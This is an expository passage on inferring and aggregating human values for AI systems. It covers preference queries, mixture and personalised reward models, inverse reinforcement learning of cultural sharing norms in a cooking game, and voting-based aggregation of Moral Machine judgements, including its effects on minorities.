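In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed result for choices between two options. They assume that each person has a linear value function and that researchers can choose pairs of options that differ in any direction of the feature space, that is, by any mixture of feature differences.

Under these conditions, a researcher can recover the population's average weights from one comparison per person. If the researcher asks one person about many random directions and averages the ones that person favours, the components perpendicular to that person's weights cancel out, so the average points in the same direction as the weights. Averaging also works across people, so the researcher can ask a different person about each direction instead. The population's average weights are enough to find the outcome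 with the highest average value.

If each person answers only one comparison question, the data do not show how much people differ around that average. Suppose half of one population wants to favour the young and half wants to favour the old, while a second population is split in the same way over whether to favour passengers. Every dilemma would come out 50–50 in both populations. A designer who wanted to avoid decisions that many people strongly oppose would need to know which issue divides them, but could not learn this from the data.

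Asking each person two questions makes it possible to distinguish the population split over age from the one split over passengers. In the first, anyone who favours the young in one age dilemma also does so in the next, while in the second, the answers to two age dilemmas are unrelated. Ge and colleagues prove that pairs of answers identify the entire distribution of weights. Single answers give all the odd moments, such as the mean. Pairs give the even moments, such as the variance, because any even power is a product of two odd powers. One answer per person can also be enough if people say whether their preference is strong.

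These results concern an unlimited population. With a finite one, estimating the finer details of the distribution takes many more people than estimating the average. The result about averages also depends on Ge and colleagues scaling everybody's weights to the same length, so that nobody cares more than anybody else overall. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) confirms that anonymous choices cannot reveal the average value without that assumption.

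### Asking the same question twice

For a single question, researchers can separate lasting disagreement from momentary variation without any model of weights. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare how often two different people disagree with how often one person gives two different answers:

lasting disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between people − disagreement within a person)

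Their measure is zero if everybody has the same probability of choosing each option, and one if the population is evenly split and nobody ever changes their answer.

In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, 63% of answers on one difficult pair of patients favoured Patient A, so two people picked at random would disagree about 47% of the time. Participants departed from their usual answer about 13% of the time, which implies that two answers from the same person would differ about 23% of the time. By this rough calculation, lasting differences between people account for the remaining 24 points, or about half of the disagreement on this pair. The true share is lower if participants remembered and repeated their earlier answers, because the calculation assumes that a person decides afresh each time.

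Repeating a question doesn't show whether people without a stable preference were torn between the options or would have preferred not to choose. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people abstain distinguishes the two. In their simulations, a system had to decide whether to average out the disagreement, personalise its answers or ask people for more information. With anonymous two-way choices, its decisions were barely better than chance. It reliably made the right decision only when it had both repeated answers and abstentions. The simulated people followed the theory's assumptions exactly, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how real respondents behave.

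Asking questions twice also requires many answers. With 400 people answering one question twice, the margin of error for lasting disagreement is about 0.1 on a scale from zero to one. A chatbot developer with thousands of prompts could collect that many answers for only a sample of them.

### Finding hidden types of people

If a dataset links several answers from each person but does not record their group, researchers can fit a mixture model. They assume that the population consists of a few types, each with its own value function, and estimate those functions and each person's type together.

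Chidambaram and colleagues do this for language models with a method they call EM-DPO. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. EM stands for expectation–maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate how likely each person is to belong to each type, given their answers and the current models.
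2. Retrain each type's model on everybody's answers, counting each person's answers in proportion to their probability of belonging to that type.

As an invented example, suppose two types are equally common and a person gives three answers. Each answer has a probability of 0.7 under the first type's model and 0.4 under the second's. Multiplying the probabilities of the three answers gives 0.343 for the first type and 0.064 for the second, so the person has an 84% probability of belonging to the first type. After one answer, the probability would be only 64%.

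The researchers tested the method on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. For training, they simulated 1,500 respondents who each answered 32 questions, and they withheld each respondent's country from the method. The table gives the share of preferences that each approach predicted correctly.

| Approach | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
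| EM-DPO with hidden types | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Separate models with countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

Compared with a single model for everybody, EM-DPO was more accurate for Britain, the smallest group in the data, and for Pakistan, but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The average gain was only about half a percentage point. EM-DPO also had a larger reward margin in all four countries. The reward margin measures how strongly a model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, and a larger margin doesn't make the model right more often.

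The simulation also left out consistent differences between people of the same country. To create a Mexican respondent, the researchers drew each answer at random from the Mexican poll results. Every simulated Mexican therefore had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers, for example, whatever their other answers. Real Mexicans who oppose the army's role may also share views on policing or the courts. A mixture model could use that pattern to find types of people that span countries, but the simulated data contained no such types.

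In a second experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues created three artificial personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and let each simulated person make only one choice. For the opposites, EM-DPO correctly predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of preferences when people chose between two options, and 58.4% for both when they chose among three. For the other personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. When the personalities were known during training, accuracy reached 71% to 77%. Adding a third option improved accuracy for the opposites, as the theory predicted, but left most of the gap between EM-DPO and the models trained with known personalities.

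A few datasets are enough to identify the types even without linked answers. For example, if nobody chooses against their own ranking, the totals for Communities A and B can only come from a mixture of 55% of people with Community A's ranking and 45% with Community B's. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that uses totals this way, fitting a small set of reward functions whose combined choices match the population's. When people sometimes choose against their own ranking, or the totals are close to 50–50, several different sets can match equally well.

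### A reward model for each person

A mixture model gives everyone of one type the same values, but personal reward models let those people differ. Halpern and colleagues explain that most users provide too little data to fit a separate model for each. These methods therefore describe each user by a few numbers and share the rest of the reward model across users, as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* does.

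Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns what the numbers should represent. One network converts some of a user's comparisons into a short list of numbers and a measure of uncertainty. The reward model takes this list as an extra input when it scores an answer. Training rewards accurate predictions but penalises lists that stray far from a common bell curve. Much like shrinkage in Kim and colleagues' model, the penalty keeps the description of a user with few or ambiguous comparisons close to the average.

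Dissenters therefore face a similar risk, and it is harder to detect. In the hierarchical model, a researcher can see that someone's weight on youth has moved from −1 to 0.33, but the numbers in a learned description usually have no such plain meaning. Average accuracy over all users can hide a failure on dissenters, so a direct check is to find users whose early answers go against the majority and measure how well the system predicts their later ones. A designer must still merge the personal models before a car can act on them.

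### The value systems of a society

Researchers sometimes want a human-readable description of a whole society. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) starts from a list of named values and uses people's choices to learn a grounding, which specifies how far each option promotes each value, and a small set of value systems, which specify how important the values are to different groups. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines a society's value system as a shared grounding, a set of group value systems, and a rule that assigns each person to one of those systems.

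The separation makes disagreements easier to interpret. Two groups of travellers might agree about which route is cheapest and which is fastest, but differ in how much they care about cost and speed. When the 2025 study applied its method to real travel choices, the groups it found also reflected the purpose of people's trips, such as shopping or business.

That result shows that the method found a meaningful pattern, but it also raises a doubt about calling the groups' priorities value systems. A person may choose the fastest route to a meeting on Friday and the cheapest route to the shops on Saturday without a change in values. If the data treat each trip separately, the same person could end up in two groups. The study proposes future work in which value systems can adapt to context.

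The shared grounding is a larger problem for cultures that disagree. Suppose two communities both value fairness most, but one thinks a fair self-driving car ignores age and the other thinks it favours people who have lived the fewest years. A model with a single definition of fairness would have to give fairness a lower weight for one of the communities. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* acknowledges that a shared grounding may not exist in multicultural societies, and suggests learning separate meanings for different people as a next step. This would need more data, because a difference in choices could then come from either the meaning of a value or its importance.

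The researcher also has to decide how many value systems to fit to a society. Fitting only one ignores disagreement, and fitting one for each person summarises nothing. In the 2025 study, solutions with few groups were hard to find. Researchers often pick the number that best predicts choices left out of the fitting, but this can overlook small communities. If a community makes up 2% of the population and merging it with a larger group lowers prediction accuracy for its members from 75% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

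## Learning a group's values from what its members do

The data so far have been answers to questions. Much of what a community values never comes up in a survey but shows in how its members treat each other. Inverse reinforcement learning uses this behaviour as evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function and a machine learns the behaviour that earns the most reward. The inverse method looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour observed.

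In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the method to two cultural groups in the United States. They compare it to how a child picks up a community's norms by watching people, and contrast it with the Moral Machine, which collects explicit judgements.

### A game in which helping has a cost

The researchers used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs each work in their own half of a kitchen. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in a pot, collects the soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. The onions are close to the stove on the left side and far from it on the right. The chef on the left can help the other by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two halves. Helping takes time away from the left chef's own soups and earns no points, because the players have separate scores.

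Each participant played three rounds of 60 seconds. The other chef was always a computer program, but participants did not know this.

| Round | Participant's side | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left (easy) | Called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed |
| 2 | Right (hard) | Left onions on the bridge for a random half of participants and never shared with the rest |
| 3 | Left (easy) | Called for help, as in round 1 |

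The participants were 300 US residents, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos in the United States as more collectivist on average, so the researchers expected them to share more. In round 1, Latino participants shared a mean of 0.24 onions per delivered soup (standard deviation 0.28), compared with 0.14 for White participants (standard deviation 0.21).

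A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001), but it is small compared with the spread within each group. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the group averages are 0.40 standard deviations apart. If sharing followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

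### From movements to a reward function

The researchers cut the recordings of round 1 into short trajectories. Each one starts when a participant picks up an onion and ends when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Of the 2,958 trajectories, 476 (16%) ended at the bridge.

Eighteen numbers describe each moment of a trajectory. Fourteen record the chef's position and orientation. The other four record whether an onion is on the bridge, whether onions are in the pot, whether the chef is holding an onion, and whether the other chef is holding one. The reward function, a small neural network, turns these 18 numbers into a score for that moment, and the trajectory's total reward is the sum of these scores.

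Because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, the researchers used a version of the method called maximum entropy, which adds an assumption about how reward leads to action:

probability of a trajectory = e^(its total reward) / sum of e^(total reward) over all possible trajectories

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* that the model should match the observed behaviour and otherwise be as random as possible.

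With only two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose, to simplify the game, that a chef with an onion can only take it to the pot or to the bridge. If chefs take 16% of onions to the bridge, the difference in reward is ln(0.16 / 0.84), or about −1.7, so the inferred reward for sharing an onion is about 1.7 lower than for cooking it.

The real game has far too many paths to list, so the computer finds the reward function in a loop:

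1. Start with a reward function that has arbitrary weights.
2. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent that earns as much of this reward as it can.
3. Count how often the agent ends up in each situation, and compare this with how often the participants did.
4. Raise the reward for situations that participants were in more often than the agent, and lower it for those they were in less often.
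5. Return to step 2, and stop when the agent behaves much like the participants.

Step 4 follows the same logic as fitting a pooled model.

The researchers ran this procedure separately on the trajectories of Latino participants and those of White participants. For comparison, they also ran it on only the trajectories that ended at the bridge and on only those that ended at the pot. They summarised each result with a sharing ratio:

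sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing / average reward per step when cooking

They first rescaled the rewards to a common range. The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino agent, the White agent and the agent trained only on cooking. The cooking agent's ratio was still above zero because sharing and cooking have some rewarded features in common, such as holding an onion.

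This order mainly confirms that the procedure works, since an agent trained on people who share more should value sharing more. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that copied each group would also reproduce its average behaviour, but they see two advantages in a reward function. First, people can inspect it. Both groups' functions put a high value on onions in the pot, for example, but the Latino function puts a higher value on the other chef having an onion. Second, a reward function can guide an agent in situations that no participant faced.

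### New kitchens and a new task

To test this second advantage, the researchers designed six new kitchens by moving the players, the onions and the counters. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, about as many in one, and more in two. Without further training, the Latino agent had a higher sharing ratio than the White agent in all six. No people played in these kitchens, so the test shows that the agents' ranking holds across different layouts, but not that either agent shares as much as its group would.

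The second test used money instead of onions. At each of 100 steps, an agent either keeps its money or gives one unit to a poorer agent. Both have random expenses averaging 1.2 units per step. The first agent's salary averages about 1.25 units per step, so it has little to spare, while the poorer agent receives about 0.25. The first agent incurs a penalty of 1 whenever its balance falls to zero.

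A reward function for onions does not apply to money, so the researchers translated it by hand. They replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource", and kept the values learned from the game.

| Agent | Reward when the other agent has money | Reward when it has money itself |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on cooking | 0 | 1 |
| White | 0.08 | 1 |
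| Latino | 0.27 | 1 |
| Trained only on sharing | 1 | 1 |

The Latino agent donated more often than the White agent, even when the researchers doubled the number of steps or changed the expenses. But the agents differed only in how much they were rewarded when the recipient had money, and a larger reward can only make giving more attractive. The experiment shows that the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 is large enough to change what an agent does. The researchers built in the link between sharing onions and giving money, so the experiment can't show that one predicts the other in people.

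Oliveira and colleagues suggest giving the same task to Latino and White participants, and say that a mismatch would mean the agents are culturally misaligned. As a reason to expect a mismatch, they cite a 2007 study by Cronk in which Maasai men in East Africa played a standard economic game about trust differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

### What the agents learned about the two groups

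Each group had its own agent, so the researchers didn't have to reconcile the groups' values. One agent trained on everybody would have learned from an average of about 0.18 onions per soup, closer to the White average only because more White people took part. In the University of Washington's announcement of the study, senior researcher Rajesh Rao suggests that a company could adapt a model to a specific culture before deploying it there. Competing sets of values still need research, according to the announcement. Separate agents are of little help in a city where both groups must share one system.

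The study also pools people within each group, so the reward function cannot show whether everybody shares about one onion in six or one person in six shares every onion. The real data probably lie in between. The standard deviations are larger than the averages, and nobody can share fewer than zero onions, which suggests that many participants shared little while a minority shared a lot. The average agent may therefore resemble few members of its group. With about ten trajectories per participant, researchers could instead fit a hierarchical model to estimate how much individuals differ.

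Some of the gap between the agents may reflect gender rather than culture. Men made up 48% of the Latino participants but only 22% of the White participants, and men shared more. The supplement describes the effect of gender both as about 10% and as double the size of the cultural difference. If it was double, or 0.20 onions per soup, the gender imbalance would account for about 0.05 of the 0.10 gap. Latino participants still shared significantly more after the researchers controlled for gender, age and political orientation. But the agents learned from the unadjusted trajectories, so the "Latino" and "White" reward functions include any effect of the imbalance.

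The measured values also changed within minutes. Participants who received help in round 2 shared much more in round 3 than in round 1, a twofold increase according to the researchers. Those who received no help shared about as much as before. Both groups had played on the harder side, so that can't explain the change. The helped participants may have wanted to return a favour, or they may have learned that players in this game are expected to share.

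The gap between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in round 1. Agents trained on round 3 could have learned noticeably different values from the same 300 people, although the lack of a significant gap doesn't prove that the groups had converged by then. None of the 18 features records how a partner behaved earlier, so the reward function cannot express a rule such as "help those who help". It would have to represent someone who follows that rule as suddenly becoming more concerned for others.

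### Actions and answers as evidence

Behaviour has some advantages over stated choices. In the game, people could ignore the call for help, help once or help constantly, whereas Moral Machine participants had to pick one of two outcomes. Helping also required a real sacrifice, although a small one. Participants were paid a flat $2 however many soups they delivered, and Oliveira and colleagues note that the low stakes may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. They suggest paying people per soup to test this.

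But actions are no easier to interpret than answers. A participant who never shares may care little about the other chef, may have overlooked the bridge, or may be concentrating on the controls. Any attempt to infer values from behaviour faces this ambiguity, and the maximum entropy formula does not remove it. Some values also produce no behaviour to observe. Drivers almost never have time to decide whether to spare a child or an older person, so researchers have to rely on questions to study the dilemma of the failed brakes.

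Another weakness is that actions reveal people's first choice but little about how they rank the other options. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If someone who can do a, b or c always does a, any reward function that ranks a highest explains the behaviour, however it ranks b and c. Asking the person to compare b with c would show which of the two they prefer.

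This gap in the evidence can change which outcome is chosen. Suppose observers watch Communities A and B in emergencies where a driver can save only one of three people, a child, an older person or a passenger. Members of A save the child, and members of B save the older person.

| Invented data from the same two communities | Share for each outcome | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with all three in danger | Child 55%, older person 45%, passenger 0% | Child |
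| Answers to every pairwise question | Borda scores: older person 0.725, child 0.55, passenger 0.225 | Older person |

Anyone looking for a compromise needs to know that Community A ranks the older person second and that Community B ranks the child last, but the actions never show either fact.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of evidence. They use comparisons to learn what each value means, including how much better one course of action serves it than another. They then use inverse reinforcement learning to infer from each agent's behaviour how much weight it gives each value. They tested the method on simulated firefighters, who balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and on simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network. These agents follow their weights by design, so the tests can't show how well the method works for people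 who don't follow theirs.

### Demonstrators with different aims

Oliveira and colleagues knew which group each participant belonged to. Other researchers have tried to recover several reward functions from mixed behaviour with no group labels. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) traces one approach to a 2011 method by Babes and others. This approach, like the mixture model for survey answers, alternates between sorting trajectories into types and fitting a reward function to each type.

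Shah and colleagues extend this approach to people who have different goals but obey the same prohibitions. In their simulation, two kinds of traveller cross a grid of 36 squares to the same destination. One prefers grass, the other prefers rocks, and neither can enter water. From 20 shuffled trajectories, ten from each kind of traveller, the method recovered both main preferences and identified the water as forbidden.

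Separating prohibitions from goals would be useful when learning from people who disagree about morals, because a pooled model tends to mix the two. But the method looks for prohibitions among the squares nobody visited, and people also avoid places for other reasons. Over 50 runs, it found about 96% of the forbidden squares on average, but about 13% of the squares it marked as forbidden were open. Applied to a community, it could mistake something nobody had a reason to do for something everybody considers wrong. It also covers only absolute prohibitions, not rules that people usually follow but sometimes break.

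The researcher has to choose the number of types in advance. Shah and colleagues warn that too few types force different aims into one distorted reward function, while too many split a single aim into duplicates. Their results suggest that the behaviour itself may give little guidance on the number. In the same 50 runs, allowing two types instead of one raised the average log-likelihood per trajectory from −203.732 to −203.699. They report that this improvement is statistically significant, but it makes a typical trajectory only about 3% more probable. Over 20 trajectories, the log-likelihood would rise by about 0.7. The Akaike information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between models, requires a rise of at least 1 for each added parameter, and the second type adds about five, so the rule would select a single type even though there were two. Methods from 2012 onwards can estimate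 the number of types from the data, but they too depend on how clearly the behaviour differs between types.

Even a method that predicts preferences well can miss most of the value systems in a population. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that has simulated agents compare courses of action, including new ones it generates as it learns, instead of relying on behaviour alone. In a driving simulation with 14 different value systems, the method found only four to six groups, yet it reproduced about 91% of the agents' preferences in comparisons it had not trained on. Small differences in how agents weighted their values rarely changed their answers, so merging similar value systems reduced accuracy only slightly.

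Some methods assume that demonstrators share one aim. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), they differ only in expertise, and the goal is to recover the single best way of acting from a mixture of good and bad attempts. This assumption is reasonable when a task has an agreed standard of success. In the cooking game, however, a researcher using such a method would have to decide whether the participants who shared their onions or those who kept them were playing badly.

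## Combining several value functions into one decision

Even with a good value function for every community, a designer may not know what a self-driving car should do, because the functions conflict wherever people disagree. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that turns individual answers into a decision. They used 18,254,285 comparisons made by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine.

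### Summarising society as one model

The system works in four steps:

1. Collect comparisons from many voters.
2. Learn a model of each voter's preferences over all possible outcomes.
3. Summarise the individual models as a single model of society.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary to work out how society would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule to pick one.

The third step speeds up the decision, since a car with failed brakes has no time to run 1.3 million models. The researchers intend the fourth step only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

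Each voter's model is a linear value function with 23 features, including the number of characters of each type, whether they are in the car and whether they are crossing legally. To turn values into choices, the researchers use the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model but draws its random errors from a bell curve:

probability of choosing A over B = Φ(value of A − value of B)

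Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given number. The researchers summarise society by averaging all the voters' weights for each feature. The car then picks the outcome with the highest value under these average weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that most of the familiar voting rules would choose the same outcome in the fourth step, or at least place it in a tie for first, so the designer has little need to choose among them. Their theorem covers any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. These rules include Borda, plurality (which counts first places) and Copeland (which counts how many other outcomes each outcome beats by a majority).

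The proof compares pairs of rankings that are identical except that two outcomes, A and B, are swapped. If the summary gives A a higher value than B, then in every such pair, the ranking that places A above B is at least as common under the summary as the other. A rule that meets the conditions therefore has no basis for choosing B and rejecting A.

The rules agree largely because a single Thurstone–Mosteller model was used to summarize people's choices. Such a model describes a society in which everybody has the same underlying values and departs from them at random, which leaves little room for the rules to give different results. Communities A and B are not like this. Suppose their members give 6 points to the outcome they rank first, 3 to the second and 0 to the third. These gaps are large enough that people almost always follow their own ranking.

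| Invented values | Child | Older person | Passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community A (55%) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Community B (45%) | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 3.30 | 4.35 | 1.35 |

The older person's average value is 1.05 points above the child's, so the summary predicts that 85% of people would spare the older person, when 55% would actually spare the child. Because of the averaging in the third step, every rule that the theorem covers picks the older person when the designer applies it to the summary. Plurality and Copeland pick the child when applied directly to the two communities, while Borda picks the older person.

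Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if a car applies Borda or Copeland to the summary, removing a losing outcome never changes the winner. Borda lacks this property when applied directly to Communities A and B, because removing the passenger makes the child win. The researchers also consider summarising society as a mixture of a few models, which could describe both communities accurately. But their theorem would no longer apply, and the designer would have to choose a voting rule after all.

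The researchers compared the summary's choices in 3,000 test dilemmas with those a Borda vote over the individual models would produce. The choices matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging was a good substitute for a Borda vote on this dataset, perhaps because most visitors share the main preferences, such as saving more lives.

The researchers could test the summary only against their own models of the voters, because nobody knows what 1.3 million voters would collectively choose in a new dilemma. These figures therefore don't show that the system makes the choices society would make. Each voter's model was learned from about 14 comparisons, fewer than its 23 weights. In simulations with 20 voters, ten features and five outcomes, learning from 30 comparisons per voter led to the correct collective choice 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with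 100 comparisons. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out across voters. They also point to a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, in which many participants answered up to 100 questions. Models of those participants predicted about 90% of their answers.

### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine how averaging treats a minority. They imagine a population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same weights. They draw each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, whose direction shows how the group trades one feature against another. If the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of cases the groups disagree about is the angle between their arrows divided by 180°.

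The average arrow lies somewhere between the two. In the disputed cases,

minority's share of wins = angle between average and majority / angle between minority and majority

If a minority of 30% has an arrow 60° from the majority's and there are two features, the arrows can be (1, 0) for the majority and (0.50, 0.87) for the minority. Their weighted average is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.50, 0.87) = (0.85, 0.26), which points 17° away from the majority's arrow. The minority therefore wins 17/60, or about 28%, of the disputed cases.

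| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Angle between average and majority | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 17° | 28% |
| 120° | 67% | 25° | 21% |
| 170° | 94% | 7° | 4% |

The minority has the least influence on the car's choices when it disagrees most with the majority. Those choices depend only on the direction of the average arrow, and when the two arrows are almost opposite, the minority's arrow mainly shortens the average and hardly turns it.

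Feffer and colleagues judge these results against proportionality, the standard that 30% of the people should win 30% of the disputes. Someone who believes majorities should decide every dispute would reject that standard, but averaging does not follow majority rule either. It lets the same 30% win more than a quarter of the disputes or almost none, depending on how far their values lie from the majority's.

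In a real system the arrows would also differ in length. The model of Noothigattu and colleagues gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently, so these people pull the average more strongly. A minority could therefore do better than in the table if its members answer consistently, and worse if they don't.

People may also misreport their values if they know how the system will use them. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its true values exactly, whatever the minority reports. Suppose the 30% minority exaggerates by reporting (0, 1), at a right angle to the majority's true arrow. The majority can report (0.90, −0.43), which leans about 25° the other way. The average is then (0.63, 0), which points in the same direction as the majority's true arrow.

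The researchers look for an equilibrium, a pair of reports from which neither group could gain by changing its own. Wherever one exists, the majority wins every disputed case. With a 30% minority, an equilibrium exists as long as the angle between the groups is below about 155°, as in the first two rows of the table. At 170° there is none, so whatever the two groups report, at least one of them could do better with a different report.

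This can happen without the groups conspiring. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that individuals would have the same incentives if they knew each group's size and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little such incentive, because they weren't setting rules for real cars. The result matters more for a system whose users know their answers will set rules that apply to them.

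One alternative is to take the median of everybody's weights on each feature. In this two-group setting, nobody gains by exaggerating, but the median always equals the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even if everybody is honest. Another method, random dictatorship, picks one person by lot and follows that person's values. A 30% minority then wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if that person is picked. Feffer and colleagues also recommend that groups have ways to discuss their differences, because they doubt that any formula can reconcile conflicting values by itself.

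### Strength of preference

Averaging assumes that a unit of value means the same thing for everyone. Suppose the only options are the child and the older person. Members of Community A prefer the child by 1 point, and members of Community B prefer the older person by 2. The child gains 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 and the older person gains 0.45 × 2 = 0.90, so the older person has the higher average value. If both margins are 1, the totals are 0.55 and 0.45, and the child does.

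If people always follow their own values, doubling all of a person's values changes neither their ranking of the options nor their choices. We therefore couldn't learn which community cares more, however many additional choices we observed.

The mistakes people make seem to offer a way to measure how much more they value one option than another, because in the Bradley–Terry model, larger differences in value make choices more consistent. But people may also choose consistently because they are attentive or follow a simple rule. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar criticism of a parallel project on allocating kidneys, arguing that a 0.9 probability of preferring a young patient to an old one doesn't mean that society values the young patient nine times as much.

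Even if consistency did measure strength, a designer with only the totals could not use it. Halpern and colleagues explain that the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula distorts large differences in value, so two populations can make the same choices overall and have different average values. Here is an invented case in which the averages point in opposite directions:

| Invented population | People who spare the child | Average advantage of the child |
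|---|---|---|
| Everybody prefers the child by 0.48 | 62% | +0.48 |
| 70% prefer the child by 2, and 30% prefer the older person by 6 | 62% | −0.40 |

A common remedy is to rescale everybody's values so that their worst outcome gets 0 and their best gets 1. This is a moral choice, because it gives the distance between best and worst the same importance for everyone. It also makes the decision depend on which outcomes are included. With only the child and the older person, both communities have a margin of 1, and the child has the higher average. If the passenger is added, Community A gives 1 to the child, 0 to the passenger and something in between to the older person. The older person then has the higher average if that middle value exceeds 0.18.

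Halpern and colleagues note that the time people take to answer can be evidence of how strongly they prefer one option. Using response times to compare communities would also require assuming that the same hesitation reflects the same strength of preference in each.

Whether the strength of a preference should count here at all is also debatable. When people choose a restaurant, a strong preference suggests they will enjoy the meal more. Respondents to the Moral Machine were judging what should happen to strangers, so a strong preference shows how convinced they are, not how much they stand to gain. A designer who adds up the strengths of these preferences gives more influence to people with firmer convictions.

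### Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's theorem

Two results from economics set limits on what any method of combining preferences can do. The first, which Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns rules that use only people's rankings. In its modern form, the theorem lists four conditions that a good rule might meet:

- It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings and always produces a complete, transitive ranking.
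- If everybody prefers A to B, the collective ranking places A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on any third outcome.
- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three outcomes, no rule meets all four conditions. Borda violates the third, since the presence of the passenger determines whether the child or the older person comes first. Majority comparison violates the first, because it can produce a majority cycle.

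The theorem doesn't show that disagreement always leads to a cycle. In Communities A and B, majorities prefer the child to the older person, the older person to the passenger, and the child to the passenger. This ranking is coherent, though it is the same as Community A's. The theorem also doesn't identify which condition a designer should give up, and it doesn't cover rules that use comparable strengths of preference.

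The second result, which John Harsanyi published in 1955, starts from richer information. It considers how people rank gambles, such as an 80% chance of sparing the child and a 20% chance of sparing the older person. Harsanyi assumed that each individual ranks gambles by their expected value, and that society does too. He also assumed that if everybody is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent as well. He proved that society's values must then have this form, apart from an added constant:

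social value = w₁ × first person's value + w₂ × second person's value + …

This gives some support to adding up values. If society must also prefer whatever everybody prefers, the weights can always be chosen so that none is negative. But the theorem does not determine the weights or require them to be equal. If we double the numbers that represent one person's values and halve that person's weight, every social decision stays the same. The theorem is therefore compatible with sparing either the child or the older person, depending on the weights. Philosophers and economists also dispute whether numbers that describe a person's attitude to gambles measure how much an outcome matters to that person.

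### Different rules, different decisions

When there is no agreed measure of how strong preferences are, a designer can use rules that need only rankings or choices. These rules give different answers for Communities A and B.

| Rule | Decision for the invented communities | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority comparison | Child | 55% prefer the child to each alternative |
| Maximal lottery | Child, with certainty | No other policy beats it on average |
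| Borda | Older person | A score of 0.725, against 0.55 for the child |
| Protecting the community with the worse-ranked result | Older person | Nobody ranks the older person last |
| Random voter | Child 55% of the time, older person 45% | The lot falls on a member of A or B |

Developers can change the rule unintentionally through small technical steps. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers collect several judgements on each pair of answers, then train the reward model only on the majority's choice. This replaces Borda with Copeland, which in the running example would change the winner from the older person to the child.

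The margin between two outcomes is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. The maximal lottery assigns a probability to each outcome so that, if we draw one outcome from it and one from any other lottery, the margin in favour of the first is, on average, zero or more. If one outcome beats each of the others by a majority, as the child does here, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1.

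Majorities can form a cycle. Among the three equal communities introduced earlier, two-thirds prefer the child to the passenger, two-thirds prefer the passenger to the older person, and two-thirds prefer the older person to the child. Every margin is one-third, so the cycle has the same structure as rock, paper, scissors, and the maximal lottery gives each outcome a probability of one-third. If it gave the child 50% and the others 25% each, a lottery that always spared the older person would beat it by an average margin of about 8 percentage points.

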